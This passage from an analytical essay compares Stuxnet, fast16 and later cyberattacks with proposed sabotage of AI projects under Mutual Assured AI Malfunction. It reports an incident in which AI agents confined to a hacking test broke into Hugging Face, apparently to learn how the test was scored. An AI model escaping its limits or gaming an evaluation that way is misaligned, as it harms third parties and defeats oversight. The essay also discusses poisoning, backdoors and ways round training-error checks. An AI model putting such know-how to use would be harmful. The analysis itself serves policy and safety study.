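The attack on Ukraine's grid in December 2015 is only loosely connected to Stuxnet. Wilson and Donnelly describe how Russian hackers used infected emails to get into the power companies' networks. They took control of the operators' screens, opened the circuit breakers, wiped computers and flooded the customer phone lines. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. Because the attackers operated the breakers by remote control, they did not need a payload like Stuxnet's. They also had a more immediate motive, since Russia was fighting Ukraine, and a month earlier saboteurs had blown up the pylons that carried Ukrainian electricity to Crimea, which Russia had annexed.

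The attack near Kyiv in December 2016 was more like Stuxnet, because the hackers used a program called Industroyer that could send commands to the switching equipment by itself. Power returned after about an hour. The Slovak security company ESET called Industroyer the biggest threat to industrial control systems since Stuxnet. But the comparison is about the type of weapon, and no analyst has shown that the hackers reused Stuxnet's code.

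Triton is the most worrying case because it targeted a safety system, as Stuxnet's valve attack had. In 2017 attackers got into a Saudi petrochemical plant and tampered with the system meant to shut it down before an explosion. A mistake in the code triggered a shutdown and exposed them, according to Wilson and Donnelly, who call the attack attempted mass homicide. That goes beyond the evidence, because the attackers may have wanted the ability to cause a disaster later without having decided to use it. The United States later blamed a Russian government research institute. Neither Russia nor Saudi Arabia was a party to the attack on Natanz, so Triton was hardly revenge for it, though its developers could have studied the published analyses of Stuxnet.

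The attacks on Iran since 2020 are more directly linked to Stuxnet, because Israel is suspected of both. Aanonsen lists a destructive cyberattack in 2020 that disrupted computers at the port of Shahid Rajaee and delayed supplies. That attack had a more recent cause than Stuxnet, an attempted attack on Israeli water systems that year, which risked chlorine poisoning and which Aanonsen attributes to Iran. In June 2022 a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed attacks on three Iranian steel companies. It released a video that seemed to show molten metal spilling in one of the plants, and said it had taken care to protect innocent people. Many observers link the group to Israel, which has not acknowledged a role.

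The steel attack resembles Stuxnet in the damage to machinery and the claim of restraint, but the attackers publicized it immediately. If Israel was behind both, Stuxnet's makers may have learned more from it than their rivals did. A government that has sabotaged one plant already has the staff and methods to sabotage another, and perhaps fewer doubts about doing so. Defenders of a single attack should count this against it, especially if the later targets are steelworks and petrol stations with no connection to a bomb.

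### How Stuxnet acquired its reputation

Imitators respond to what they believe an attack achieved, which may be more than it did. Aanonsen argues that scholars, officials, journalists and companies created the strategic importance of cyber operations, partly through the way they talked about Stuxnet. American officials warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" even though their own government had the most impressive such weapon. According to Aanonsen, these warnings contributed to a rise in spending on cyber capabilities around the world. The predicted catastrophe did not happen, and research on cyber deterrence became much less popular after 2016, when Russian interference in the American election drew attention to a different threat.

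On this argument, the practical precedent may not depend on how many centrifuges Stuxnet broke. If foreign generals read that code had replaced an air strike, they might ask for a similar weapon even though Natanz kept enriching uranium. But Aanonsen studies mainly Western debates and does not show what Russian or Iranian planners believed, or that these debates led any of them to attack. Stuxnet's reputation was also useful. Many engineers had thought industrial control systems needed little protection, and Aanonsen credits Stuxnet's discovery with shaping how companies now defend them.

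Segal, in *Cyber Conflict After Stuxnet*, thinks the worm's most widespread effect was to expand people's sense of what was possible, though he says this is difficult to measure. He wonders how much of the later activity was a response to Stuxnet rather than to the general pace of cyberattacks and Edward Snowden's revelations about American surveillance. He considers Stuxnet important but "not singular".

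### What could show that the precedent caused an attack

A later attack is not a cost of Stuxnet just because it came afterwards. Let *p*₁ be the chance of a given attack after Stuxnet, and *p*₀ the chance if Stuxnet had never happened. If Stuxnet never prevented such an attack, the probability that it made the difference in a case that did occur is

1 − *p*₀ / *p*₁.

If Russia had a 30 per cent chance of attacking Ukraine's grid without Stuxnet's example and a 33 per cent chance with it, the probability that the attack happened because of the example is about 9 per cent. If the discovery of Stuxnet also prevented attacks by leading some companies to protect their plants, the net harm is smaller, and there could even be a net benefit.

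Even if Stuxnet raised the chance of one attack as costly as NotPetya by only one percentage point, the expected cost would be about $100 million, more than 30 times Rowe's estimate of all Stuxnet's collateral damage. That is a lot to risk for breaking centrifuges that Iran could replace within months, though not for preventing a war. Premise 5 therefore depends heavily on whether Stuxnet averted an Israeli strike.

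Shared code is the easiest evidence to check for whether a later attack drew on Stuxnet. Duqu, a spying program found in 2011, closely resembles Stuxnet, most likely because people with access to Stuxnet's source code wrote it. But copied fragments can be a false clue, and an attacker who copied only the idea would leave no trace in the code. Similar methods are weaker evidence, because engineers facing the same problem often find the same solution.

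Stuxnet was discovered in June 2010, so its discovery cannot have inspired work that began earlier. American authorities have traced the campaign by the hackers later blamed for the Ukrainian blackouts back to at least 2011. Those hackers could have been imitating Stuxnet, but they may have started planning before it was discovered.

The best evidence of whether Stuxnet influenced later attacks would come from the attackers' own records. The closest so far is an April 2013 briefing in which the NSA credited Iran with "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". But this is a rival agency's judgement, and the lesson it describes came from the wiper that hit Iran's oil industry, not from Stuxnet. Russian planning papers would be more informative. If a paper from 2009 already proposed blacking out Ukrainian cities by cyberattack, it would count strongly against Stuxnet's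 influence. A 2011 funding request that cited Natanz as proof that such weapons work would be evidence for it, unless the planners already wanted the weapons and cited Stuxnet only to get the money.

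## Corrupting calculations and AI models without breaking machines

Silent corruption is sabotage that leaves machines intact but makes a system give wrong results while it appears to work. It is an obvious way to attack an AI project, because an AI model is the result of a long calculation. The harm depends on who relies on the wrong results, which the attacker seldom controls, so silent corruption may not be milder than Stuxnet even though it breaks nothing.

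### How fast16 falsified simulated explosions

The clearest known case is fast16, a program whose components date from the summer of 2005. Its name surfaced in 2017, when a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked tools stolen from the NSA. One file contained instructions for the agency's operators on what to do if they found other attackers' software on a computer, and the entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, published in Zero Day, reports that somebody uploaded a copy to a public malware-scanning service in October 2017. A researcher at the security firm SentinelOne found it in 2019 but could not work out what it did until he and a colleague used AI to analyze it. SentinelLABS published the first public analysis, *fast16*, in April 2026.

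SentinelLABS found that the code tampered with high-precision engineering software so that it produced false numbers. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the targeted programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to model car crashes, materials and explosions. The code acted only on simulations of high explosives, and only once the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. It then lowered some of the results, chiefly the pressure.

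That density is the best clue to the code's purpose. Steel has a density of about 8 grams per cubic centimetre, uranium about 19, and osmium, the densest natural element, less than 23. A material can reach 30 only under enormous pressure. In an implosion weapon, explosives compress a uranium core, which makes neutrons more likely to split other nuclei before they escape and sets off an explosive chain reaction. Symantec concludes that the code was looking for simulations of uranium in such a weapon. The Institute for Science and International Security agrees in an analysis that Homeland Security News Wire reprinted as *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*. It adds that the material is far denser than the metals that commercial users of these programs commonly study.

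The attackers seem to have followed their target for years. Symantec found separate tampering rules for up to ten builds of the simulation software, and the attackers apparently added rules for an older build after those for a newer one. The engineers may have blamed a new version for their strange results and gone back to the old one, and the attackers may have learned of this and adapted. Symantec calls this evidence anecdotal.

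The code copied itself to other computers on the target's network but not beyond it. SentinelLABS points out that engineers could have exposed the sabotage by repeating a calculation on a separate system, so the attackers spread the code to try to make every computer on the site give the same wrong answer.

### What is still unknown about fast16

Nobody has established who wrote fast16. The leaked file suggests that the NSA knew about the program and wanted its own operators to leave it alone, which would make sense if the program belonged to the United States or an ally. According to Zero Day, the likely author is the United States, Israel or another ally.

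The victims are also unidentified. Zero Day describes nuclear experts as certain that the target was Iran, but David Albright, the expert it quotes, cannot exclude North Korea or possibly Syria, though he says the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran. Iran did have a suitable programme, the Amad Plan, which the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) describes as a crash effort in the early 2000s whose engineers drew up a basic design for an implosion weapon. Albright thinks some of this work continued after the apparent halt of 2003 as computer simulation without physical tests. If so, the engineers had little else to check their results against.

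The effect is the least certain of all. Symantec says it is unclear how the users reacted, and that an expert might have noticed inconsistencies because the code changed some values but not others that depend on them. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis that predates Symantec's, calls the operation a likely success, based on the code's quality rather than evidence from the victims. Albright thinks it could have been very disruptive, by wasting the engineers' time and lowering their morale. There is no public estimate of the delay, so fast16 shows that such sabotage is possible but provides almost no evidence that code delays a project as effectively as bombs do.

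### How fast16 compares with Stuxnet

| | Stuxnet | fast16 |
|---|---|---|
| What it falsified | Readings from working machinery | Results of simulated explosions |
| Confinement | Spread to tens of thousands of outside computers | Built to stay on the target's network |
| Physical harm | Probably most of the roughly 1,000 centrifuges lost; one unconfirmed death | None known |
| Time undetected | About three years | More than 20 years until the first public analysis |
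| What the target check recognized | An enrichment plant, whatever the uranium was for | A simulation that closely resembled a nuclear weapon |

Fast16 probably stayed secret in large part because its spread was confined. Analysts found Stuxnet after it caused trouble on an outsider's computer, and fast16 was much less likely to reach one. But fast16 may have gone undiscovered for less than 20 years, since the victims could have found the code and kept quiet.

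SentinelLABS also says that fast16 came at least five years before Stuxnet, but it is counting from the date on fast16 to the discovery of Stuxnet. Zero Day treats the two as contemporaries because Stuxnet's first control servers were registered in November 2005. *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, by the Chinese security firm Antiy, roughly agrees, accepting that fast16 was earlier but by much less than five years.

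The case for a just cause is stronger for fast16 than for Stuxnet. The centrifuges at Natanz could have been making reactor fuel, whereas hardly any civilians need to simulate explosives compressing uranium. However, a simulated weapon is even further from a usable bomb than a working centrifuge. If Iran was the target, the attackers were also preparing the sabotage during negotiations. Two of fast16's components date from June and July 2005, before Iran's talks with European governments reached an impasse in early August, though nobody knows when the attackers first used the code.

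### Whether false results are harmless

A defender of fast16 can compare it to a ruse of war. Armies are allowed to leave false maps for the enemy to find, and feeding false numbers to weapon designers seems no worse. It also hurts nobody directly. But a false map remains dangerous after the army loses track of it. If the enemy's survey office copies it into a hiking guide, people who had no part in the war may fall off a cliff.

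Silent corruption differs from other sabotage because victims do not know their equipment has failed, so they keep using it and make decisions based on false results. A pilot whose altimeter reads 300 metres too high, for example, may try to land in fog, which a pilot with no altimeter would know to avoid. The attacker can confine the code to one network, but not the false results, which people carry elsewhere in designs, reports and products.

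The danger depends on the direction of the error. Engineers waste months fixing a problem that does not exist if a good design appears to fail, but somebody may build a bad design if it appears to work. Zero Day describes fast16 as making the engineers see too little pressure and think their design had failed. But when Symantec tested the code, the simulated material compressed more than it should have, which could make a design look better than it was. Symantec leaves open which error the victims saw.

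SentinelLABS warned that errors of this kind could degrade engineered systems over time or even contribute to "catastrophic damage". Symantec had not yet confirmed what the code targeted, and SentinelLABS's candidates still included a Chinese program for designing buildings and a Portuguese one for modelling water. Antiy extends the warning to collapsing bridges and bursting dams. Those scenarios don't fit Symantec's findings, because a simulated bridge contains no high explosives and nothing with a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Antiy also describes the changes as too small to notice in a single calculation, but some of the rules Symantec found could cut a value by more than half.

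The narrow trigger therefore protected nearly everyone outside a weapons programme, but people inside one much less. Albright mentions that engineers who saw too little pressure might have decided to use more explosive, which could have caused further problems. He highly doubts that the false results ever reached real devices. His doubt is reasonable, since repeated failures give engineers a reason to delay building anything. But it relies on a prediction about how frustrated people behave, and the safety of technicians handling explosives would have depended on that prediction without their knowledge.

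An attacker who wants to delay a project without injuring anyone should therefore make good work look bad and avoid making bad work look good. This is at least possible to plan with a bomb design, because the attackers know which results the engineers hope for, but it is much harder with an AI model.

### Why a spoiled training run can pass for ordinary failure

A training run is the computation, on many chips, that produces an AI model. A large run takes weeks or months. The computer repeatedly measures how badly the model predicts its training data (the loss) and adjusts the model's internal numbers (the weights) to reduce the loss. Nobody knows in advance what the weights should be, so developers can't compare theirs with a correct answer, and repeating the whole run as a check would usually cost too much.

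Ordinary faults are also common. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite two developers' reports of silent hardware errors, in which a chip returns a wrong number without warning. Meta blamed such errors for six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training, and Google estimated that such an error occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini model. Poor data, software bugs and badly chosen settings can also spoil a training run.

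Suppose that 20 per cent of a developer's runs disappoint for ordinary reasons, that a rival sabotages 1 per cent of all runs, and that every sabotaged run disappoints. When a run disappoints, the probability that sabotage was the cause is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 5 per cent.

The developer would be right to suspect its own engineers, data or chips first, much as Iran's engineers suspected faulty parts. It might also abandon a good research idea because the sabotaged run made the idea look useless, so the sabotage could delay the project by more than the time lost on that run.

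### Experiments on silent errors and poisoned data

The closest public evidence about corrupted training comes from accidental hardware faults. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because they made silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using software that made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

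Twelve of the 15 faulty machines made errors in the first experiment, which checked individual parts of the computation. On the worst machine, about 3 per cent of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while on six others the rate was below one in 100 million. Together, the errors changed any single adjustment of the weights by at most about 5 per cent of its correct size. Over longer training the loss stayed close to normal, but the weights drifted away from those on the healthy machine. The results were sometimes worse in fine-tuning, the shorter stage in which developers adapt a trained model to particular tasks. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as good as the healthy ones, but in some runs the loss jumped suddenly, and some of these jumps ruined the weights completely.

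A normal loss does not prove that training produced the intended model. A model other than the intended one may still work, because very different weights can perform equally well.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors into two small models with about 124 million and 135 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In each run they corrupted 100,000 values in 1 per cent of the training steps and compared the loss with that of repeated clean runs. The largest immediate jumps in loss mostly faded as training continued. Errors in one part of the computation barely changed the loss at the time but left the largest difference at the end. A developer who watches for sudden jumps could therefore miss the most lasting damage. However, the final losses of the clean runs differed by less than 0.0005, so even a difference many times larger than this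 normal variation can matter little in practice.

Data poisoning corrupts a model even though the computation works correctly. An attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, sometimes to create a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) tested this on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Nearly the same number of poisoned examples succeeded at every size, even though the largest models trained on 20 times as much clean data. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it.

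Suppose an attacker needs 100 bad documents to poison a model trained on a million. Under the old assumption, the attacker would need 2,000 to poison a model trained on 20 million. The new result suggests that roughly 100 would still be enough, so a larger project gets little protection from its size.

These experiments are difficult to extrapolate to sabotage of a leading AI project. The largest AI models are far bigger than any tested. Faulty chips also make errors at random, while a saboteur would choose the errors that do the most lasting damage, so the hardware studies may understate the threat. But a saboteur would first have to get into a guarded system and stay there unnoticed, and the studies did not test how hard that is.

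### When people use the sabotaged model

A failed centrifuge stays in the plant, but a sabotaged AI model that works well enough to release may spread its hidden defect to millions of people within days. Those people are not liable to attack. Most will never have heard of the project the attacker feared, and many may live in other countries, including the attacker's own.

Let *d* be the chance that the developer releases the model with the defect still in it, *n* the number of times people use it, *f* the additional rate of harmful failures per use, and *h* the harm of each failure. Then

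expected harm to users = *d* × *n* × *f* × *h*.

Suppose ten million people each ask a model ten questions a day for 100 days, which makes *n* 10 billion. If sabotage adds one fatal mistake in every 10 million answers, 1,000 people die. Even if the chance that the developer releases the defective model is only 1 per cent, the expected toll is 10, close to the 11 people who died in the air raid on Osirak. These numbers are invented, and most wrong answers harm nobody, but the example shows how a tiny defect in a popular product can kill as many people as a bomb. The formula doesn't include the number of infected computers, which is the main issue in the argument about Stuxnet's spread, and the attacker might have infected only one.

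Sabotage could also make a model less safe without making it much less capable. Developers train models to refuse requests for dangerous help, such as with building weapons, and to stay within the limits their users set. They often do this in fine-tuning, the stage in which some of Ma and colleagues' runs went badly wrong. Loss and ordinary performance don't reliably show whether this safety training has survived. The studies of silent hardware errors don't establish that such errors weaken safety training, but an attacker who corrupts a run has little reason to assume that the damage will be limited to the model's abilities.

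Corrupting a rival's training run may leave a product that people use, whereas stopping the run leaves nothing to release. If the attacker acted because the rival's AI might be dangerous, corrupting it would be perverse, because that would make an AI system the rival can't control more likely. Anyone who favours threatening rival AI projects with sabotage, as in the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), therefore needs to say which kind they mean.

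The developer's choice to release the model is a weak excuse for the attacker who corrupted it. Someone who secretly switches the labels on a pharmacy's bottles can't put all the blame on the pharmacist who dispenses them, because the deception made the pharmacist's choice dangerous. The developer also shares the blame if it saw warning signs and released the model anyway.

### Whether testing would catch the defect

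The best reply is that developers test their models before release. Badly damaged models should fail those tests, and developers have no commercial reason to sell a model that disappoints. Developers can also check the training itself. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that silent errors can look like harmless noise but can also cause jumps in loss or stop a model from improving. They built a detector for suspicious adjustments and repeated the latest training step whenever it raised an alarm. This largely prevented the damage in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues' safeguards kept training close to normal and slowed it by only about 2 to 7 per cent.

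These safeguards are designed to catch accidental errors, though. One check in *TrainSDC* does part of the calculation twice and compares the answers, on the assumption that a temporary hardware fault will not corrupt both in the same way. The makers of fast16 prepared for that kind of check in 2005 by trying to make every computer on the network produce the same errors. A saboteur with similar access to an AI developer's network might be able to falsify the developer's tests too.

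Tests before release are better at finding common failures than rare ones. Under the rule of thumb that limits what we can infer from Stuxnet's clean record, a tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure to be confident that the failure rate is below one in 10 million. Models also make mistakes without sabotage, so the tester would have to detect a small rise in an existing error rate, which takes even more trials. A backdoor is even harder to find because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger.

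The attacker also can't be sure how carefully its rival tests its model. Other governments most fear a secret project racing to finish first, and such a project may skip tests. Its staff might use the model internally, for example to write software, before they finish checking it.

Testing protects the public fairly well from gross sabotage but much less well from subtle sabotage. If sabotage ruins a model so badly that nobody would release it, the developer loses months of work and users are unharmed. A defect slight enough to pass the tests doesn't delay the project, and it gives users a worse product. Subtle corruption makes sense as counterproliferation only if it leads the developers to think their project is failing, and an attacker can hardly achieve that effect precisely when nobody knows what the model's correct weights are.

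An AI project that fails is safer for the public if it fails conspicuously. At Natanz, the attackers' wish to stay hidden may have protected the workers, but attackers who wanted to hide their sabotage of an AI project would favour small defects that nobody notices, which are the most dangerous kind for users.

An attacker who corrupts a model also has a duty to warn its developer if a release seems imminent. The warning would have to be specific enough to act on, which means revealing that the sabotage took place and probably how. A government unwilling to give such a warning should not silently corrupt a system that the public might come to depend on.

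## Cyber sabotage and strikes on AI projects compared

The best-known proposal for sabotaging AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They fear that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate all the others. They expect that rivals would sabotage any aggressive bid for dominance before it succeeded, and that the prospect of sabotage would discourage states from making one. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

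### From spying to missiles

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating measures that a worried state could take. The table's last column adds the closest case from the history of nuclear and industrial sabotage.

| Step | What it might mean for an AI project | Nearest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Agents or hackers collect details of the project | Duqu, the spying program related to Stuxnet |
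| Covert sabotage | Hackers quietly degrade a training run, or an insider tampers with the data | fast16 |
| Overt cyberattack | Code disables a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant | The blackouts in Ukraine |
| Kinetic strike | Missiles destroy the data centre | The raid on Osirak |
| Wider hostilities | The state threatens things unrelated to AI | The war on Iran in 2026 |

Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of AI projects to Stuxnet. Both are secret, but the fast16 malware, which falsified calculations, is a closer match for a spoiled training run. They also write that some cyberattacks could severely disrupt a project with "minimal diplomatic fallout" because they leave few signs of an intruder. That was true of Stuxnet only until analysts found it, after which Iran probably retaliated in part by attacking a Saudi oil company and American banks.

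An AI developer would also be more suspicious than Iran's engineers, who had no reason to expect a worm. MAIM works only if every developer expects sabotage, so a state relying on it can't count on rivals to blame a failed training run on bad luck.

Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to build large data centres away from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would endanger fewer people. A strike on a remote data centre with almost no staff might kill nobody. This matters a great deal for the argument that cyber sabotage does less harm than a military strike, because those who make it usually assume that bombs would fall where people live and work.

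Proponents of AI deterrence deny that they are advocating attacks and say they are describing how states are likely to behave. But they also recommend policies, such as improving the ability to disable AI projects by cyberattack. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the original paper both predicts that rivals will use sabotage to prevent any one state from racing ahead and claims that people should try to bring this situation about. Even if proponents hope that nobody has to carry out the threat, it is credible only if a government is prepared to attack, so they still have to show that the attack would be justified.

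### Whether building a powerful AI is a just cause

Stuxnet's makers could at least point to Security Council resolutions that Iran was defying. No treaty forbids states from building powerful AI, and the Council has not ordered anyone to stop building it.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a bid for dominance is itself aggression, which would make sabotage self-defence. They argue that the only state with superhuman AI scientists might quickly develop weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and that its rivals could not trust a promise to use them peacefully.

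The claim of self-defence has the same weakness as at Natanz. Training a model is not an attack, and a company that trains one to sell it has shown no intent to injure anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja describe the sabotage as pre-emptive, but they expect fully automated AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence. A government would then still have to develop weapons and decide to use them. Sabotage at the start of that process would therefore be preventive, which is harder to justify than pre-emption.

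Their second argument is better. Developers might lose control of a system that designs its own successors, which would endanger even their allies. Someone whose neighbour stores petrol in his cellar has a legitimate complaint even if the neighbour means no harm. This argument doesn't require the attacker to guess a rival's intentions, which was the least certain part of the case against Iran.

The argument for sabotaging an AI project because nobody could control it requires a technical judgement that the project is likely to get out of control, and experts disagree about that. A government that runs its own fully automated research project can't use this argument to justify sabotaging a rival's, because the argument also applies to its own.

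The fear of domination may also be mistaken. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that progress may be gradual enough for no country to gain a large lead, that a rival might steal the model, and that nuclear forces could probably survive. Delaney later estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that China would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. That is an estimate of what China would believe, and even a sincere fear is not a just cause without good evidence.

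Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about how governments will behave, but a change in norms does not show that the new norm is acceptable. People in 1930 would also have been shocked to learn that governments would soon bomb whole cities.

Even if some AI projects are dangerous enough to attack, a state has to identify them. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AIs engineer the next generation without human help. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replies in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers could approach this line in small steps, none of which would clearly cross it. General improvements, for instance in programming, also make a model better at AI research,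 even if nobody intended that.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state watching from a distance could sabotage the wrong project. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 large AI projects are dangerous, and that a spy agency correctly flags 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. It would flag 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones. If its government sabotaged all 140, about two thirds of the targets would be harmless.

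Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor intelligence makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a mistaken warning does less harm to a project if the government's policy is to ask questions before it acts.

### Delay when work can resume from saved copies

A broken centrifuge was useless, but a developer whose training run fails can usually restart from a saved copy of the model, because developers save the weights regularly to recover from ordinary faults. MIRI argues that developers would probably notice interference before training ended, because they track a model's performance closely, and could return to the last good copy.

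If the machines survive, the delay is roughly

time since the last clean copy + time to find and repair the fault.

Suppose hackers start to corrupt a training run on day 40. If the developer notices on day 60 and spends five days finding the cause, it has lost 25 days. If the hackers had instead cut the power for three days, the developer would have noticed at once and lost little more than three days. Covert sabotage can therefore cause a longer delay than an obvious interruption, but only if it stays hidden long enough or also spoils the saved copies of the model.

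Code can also break hardware, as Stuxnet did, but MIRI doubts such an attack would reach nearly all of a rival's machines. The AI chips may be of several makes and housed in buildings run by different companies, and staff who see chips failing can turn off the power before the damage spreads.

A missile strike destroys more than cyber sabotage does, but the saved copies may be elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could move its training to another site or rebuild. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are hard to put underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Their argument that an attack would cause a long delay is therefore much stronger for physical strikes than for cyber sabotage.

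Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think deterrence could slow AI development but not halt it permanently, because progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on a few large clusters. Suppose a strike destroys the machines just before a six-month training run, and replacing them takes six months. If researchers use the wait to find a way to do the same run with a third less computing, the run will take four months once it starts, and the strike will have delayed the model by four months instead of six.

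The expected delay also affects whether the threat would work. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman and colleagues argue that a state which halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If so, a threatened state has little reason to stop. A government that thinks a rival has a 60 per cent chance of stopping its project would still expect a 40 per cent chance of success if it continued, and none if it gave up.

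Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence, because the threat might push developers towards safer methods or force them to spend money on protection. This is reasonable, but a threat that only partly deters has to be carried out more often, and people who defend MAIM have to account for the harm those attacks cause.

MIRI's essay includes limited evidence from exercises in which players act as governments in an AI crisis. The American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued more slowly. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes stopped AI development. He says the sample is limited. Such games also mostly show what their designers and players already think is possible.

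Delaney estimates a chance of about 60 per cent that China, if it expected to lose its power, would delay American AI by at least six months. He also estimates a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplied by his 70 per cent chance that China will fear losing its power, these give roughly a 25 per cent chance that MAIM describes what will happen. The figures are one analyst's judgements, and he admits that the two 60 per cent estimates affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

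### Chips, clouds and power plants that other people use

Natanz served only Iran's nuclear programme, but an AI data centre may train the model an attacker fears and also run software for hospitals, banks and schools. Delaney observes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so a victim may see an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended.

Target checks would also be harder to design. Stuxnet's payload could look for a rare arrangement of motors, but many companies and universities use the same AI chips for all kinds of work. Code that recognized only the chips could damage a weather forecast or a drug trial. The attacker would have to identify the particular training run, which requires the kind of inside knowledge that Stuxnet's makers had.

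A power supply that a data centre shares with homes is perhaps the worst target. A cyberattack on the local power plant might leave people without heating or working medical equipment while the data centre kept running, at least for a while, because many data centres have batteries and generators and most homes do not.

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. These were commercial cloud sites, so the attacks are poor evidence of how long a strike would delay an AI project. But the sites' customers lost services, which shows that a strike on a data centre can affect businesses that have no part in a war.

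Remote data centres built only for training would avoid much of this harm. A missile strike on one that is far from towns, has its own power supply and serves no outside customers might be more discriminate than code that spreads through a shared cloud. Delaney suggests such siting for people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence, partly because it would lower the risk of escalation. The effect on escalation is less certain, because the government under attack would lose the same valuable project wherever it stood. Remote siting might also make a rival more willing to strike, just as cheap cyber weapons may make states more willing to use sabotage.

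### Malfunction, sabotage or an accident by another company

A failed training run has many possible causes, so covert sabotage is fairly easy to disguise. Wildeford and Delaney count this against MAIM, because nuclear deterrence relied on each side knowing who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution or retaliation. The saboteur acts because a project seems dangerous, and fear of sabotage can discourage such projects even if nobody can prove who was responsible.

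Their reply works for the project itself, since sabotage ruins a run no matter who did it, but not for the rest of their plan. They say that early, limited attacks can show a rival that it has crossed a line. For that, the rival has to know that it was attacked, by whom and why. If a developer thinks its chips were faulty, it won't know that it has been warned, and if it blames the wrong country, it will misunderstand the warning.

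A government that loses an important AI project will still need to know who was responsible so it can decide whether to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney worry about an attack by a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator.

Something similar happened in July 2026, when an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, which were supposed to be confined to a test of their hacking ability. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. It judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

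No state was behind this intrusion, and both companies were American. If the agents had broken into a Chinese developer during a political crisis, Beijing might well have suspected the US government. Even OpenAI would not have known what had happened until a week after the attack ended, and Beijing would then have had to decide whether to believe OpenAI. After this incident, an actual saboteur can also claim that an attack was a runaway test.

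MAIM makes such confusion more dangerous. If governments have announced that they will sabotage each other's AI projects, an intrusion at an AI company looks like the first step in an escalation. A state that wants to use MAIM therefore also needs a quick and trusted way to tell its rival that an intrusion was an accident.

Overt cyberattacks pose a different risk, nuclear escalation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the American nuclear policy of 2018, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might reasonably think that attacking an American power plant to stop an AI project could lead to nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar threat to argue that vague red lines can deter. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, they say, even though the United States has never said exactly what would bring a nuclear response. But if the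 threat of nuclear retaliation protects the grid, it also protects the AI projects that run on it, which makes threats of overt cyberattacks on those projects much less credible.

### What happens if developers harden their networks

Cyber sabotage may not remain a workable alternative to strikes on AI projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that important projects will probably become much more secure, partly because developers can use large numbers of AI systems to find and fix flaws. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, MAIM would depend entirely on missiles. They call this a dangerously unstable situation, in which a state might wrongly conclude that a rival was training its most advanced system at a particular data centre, fire at it and risk a nuclear war.

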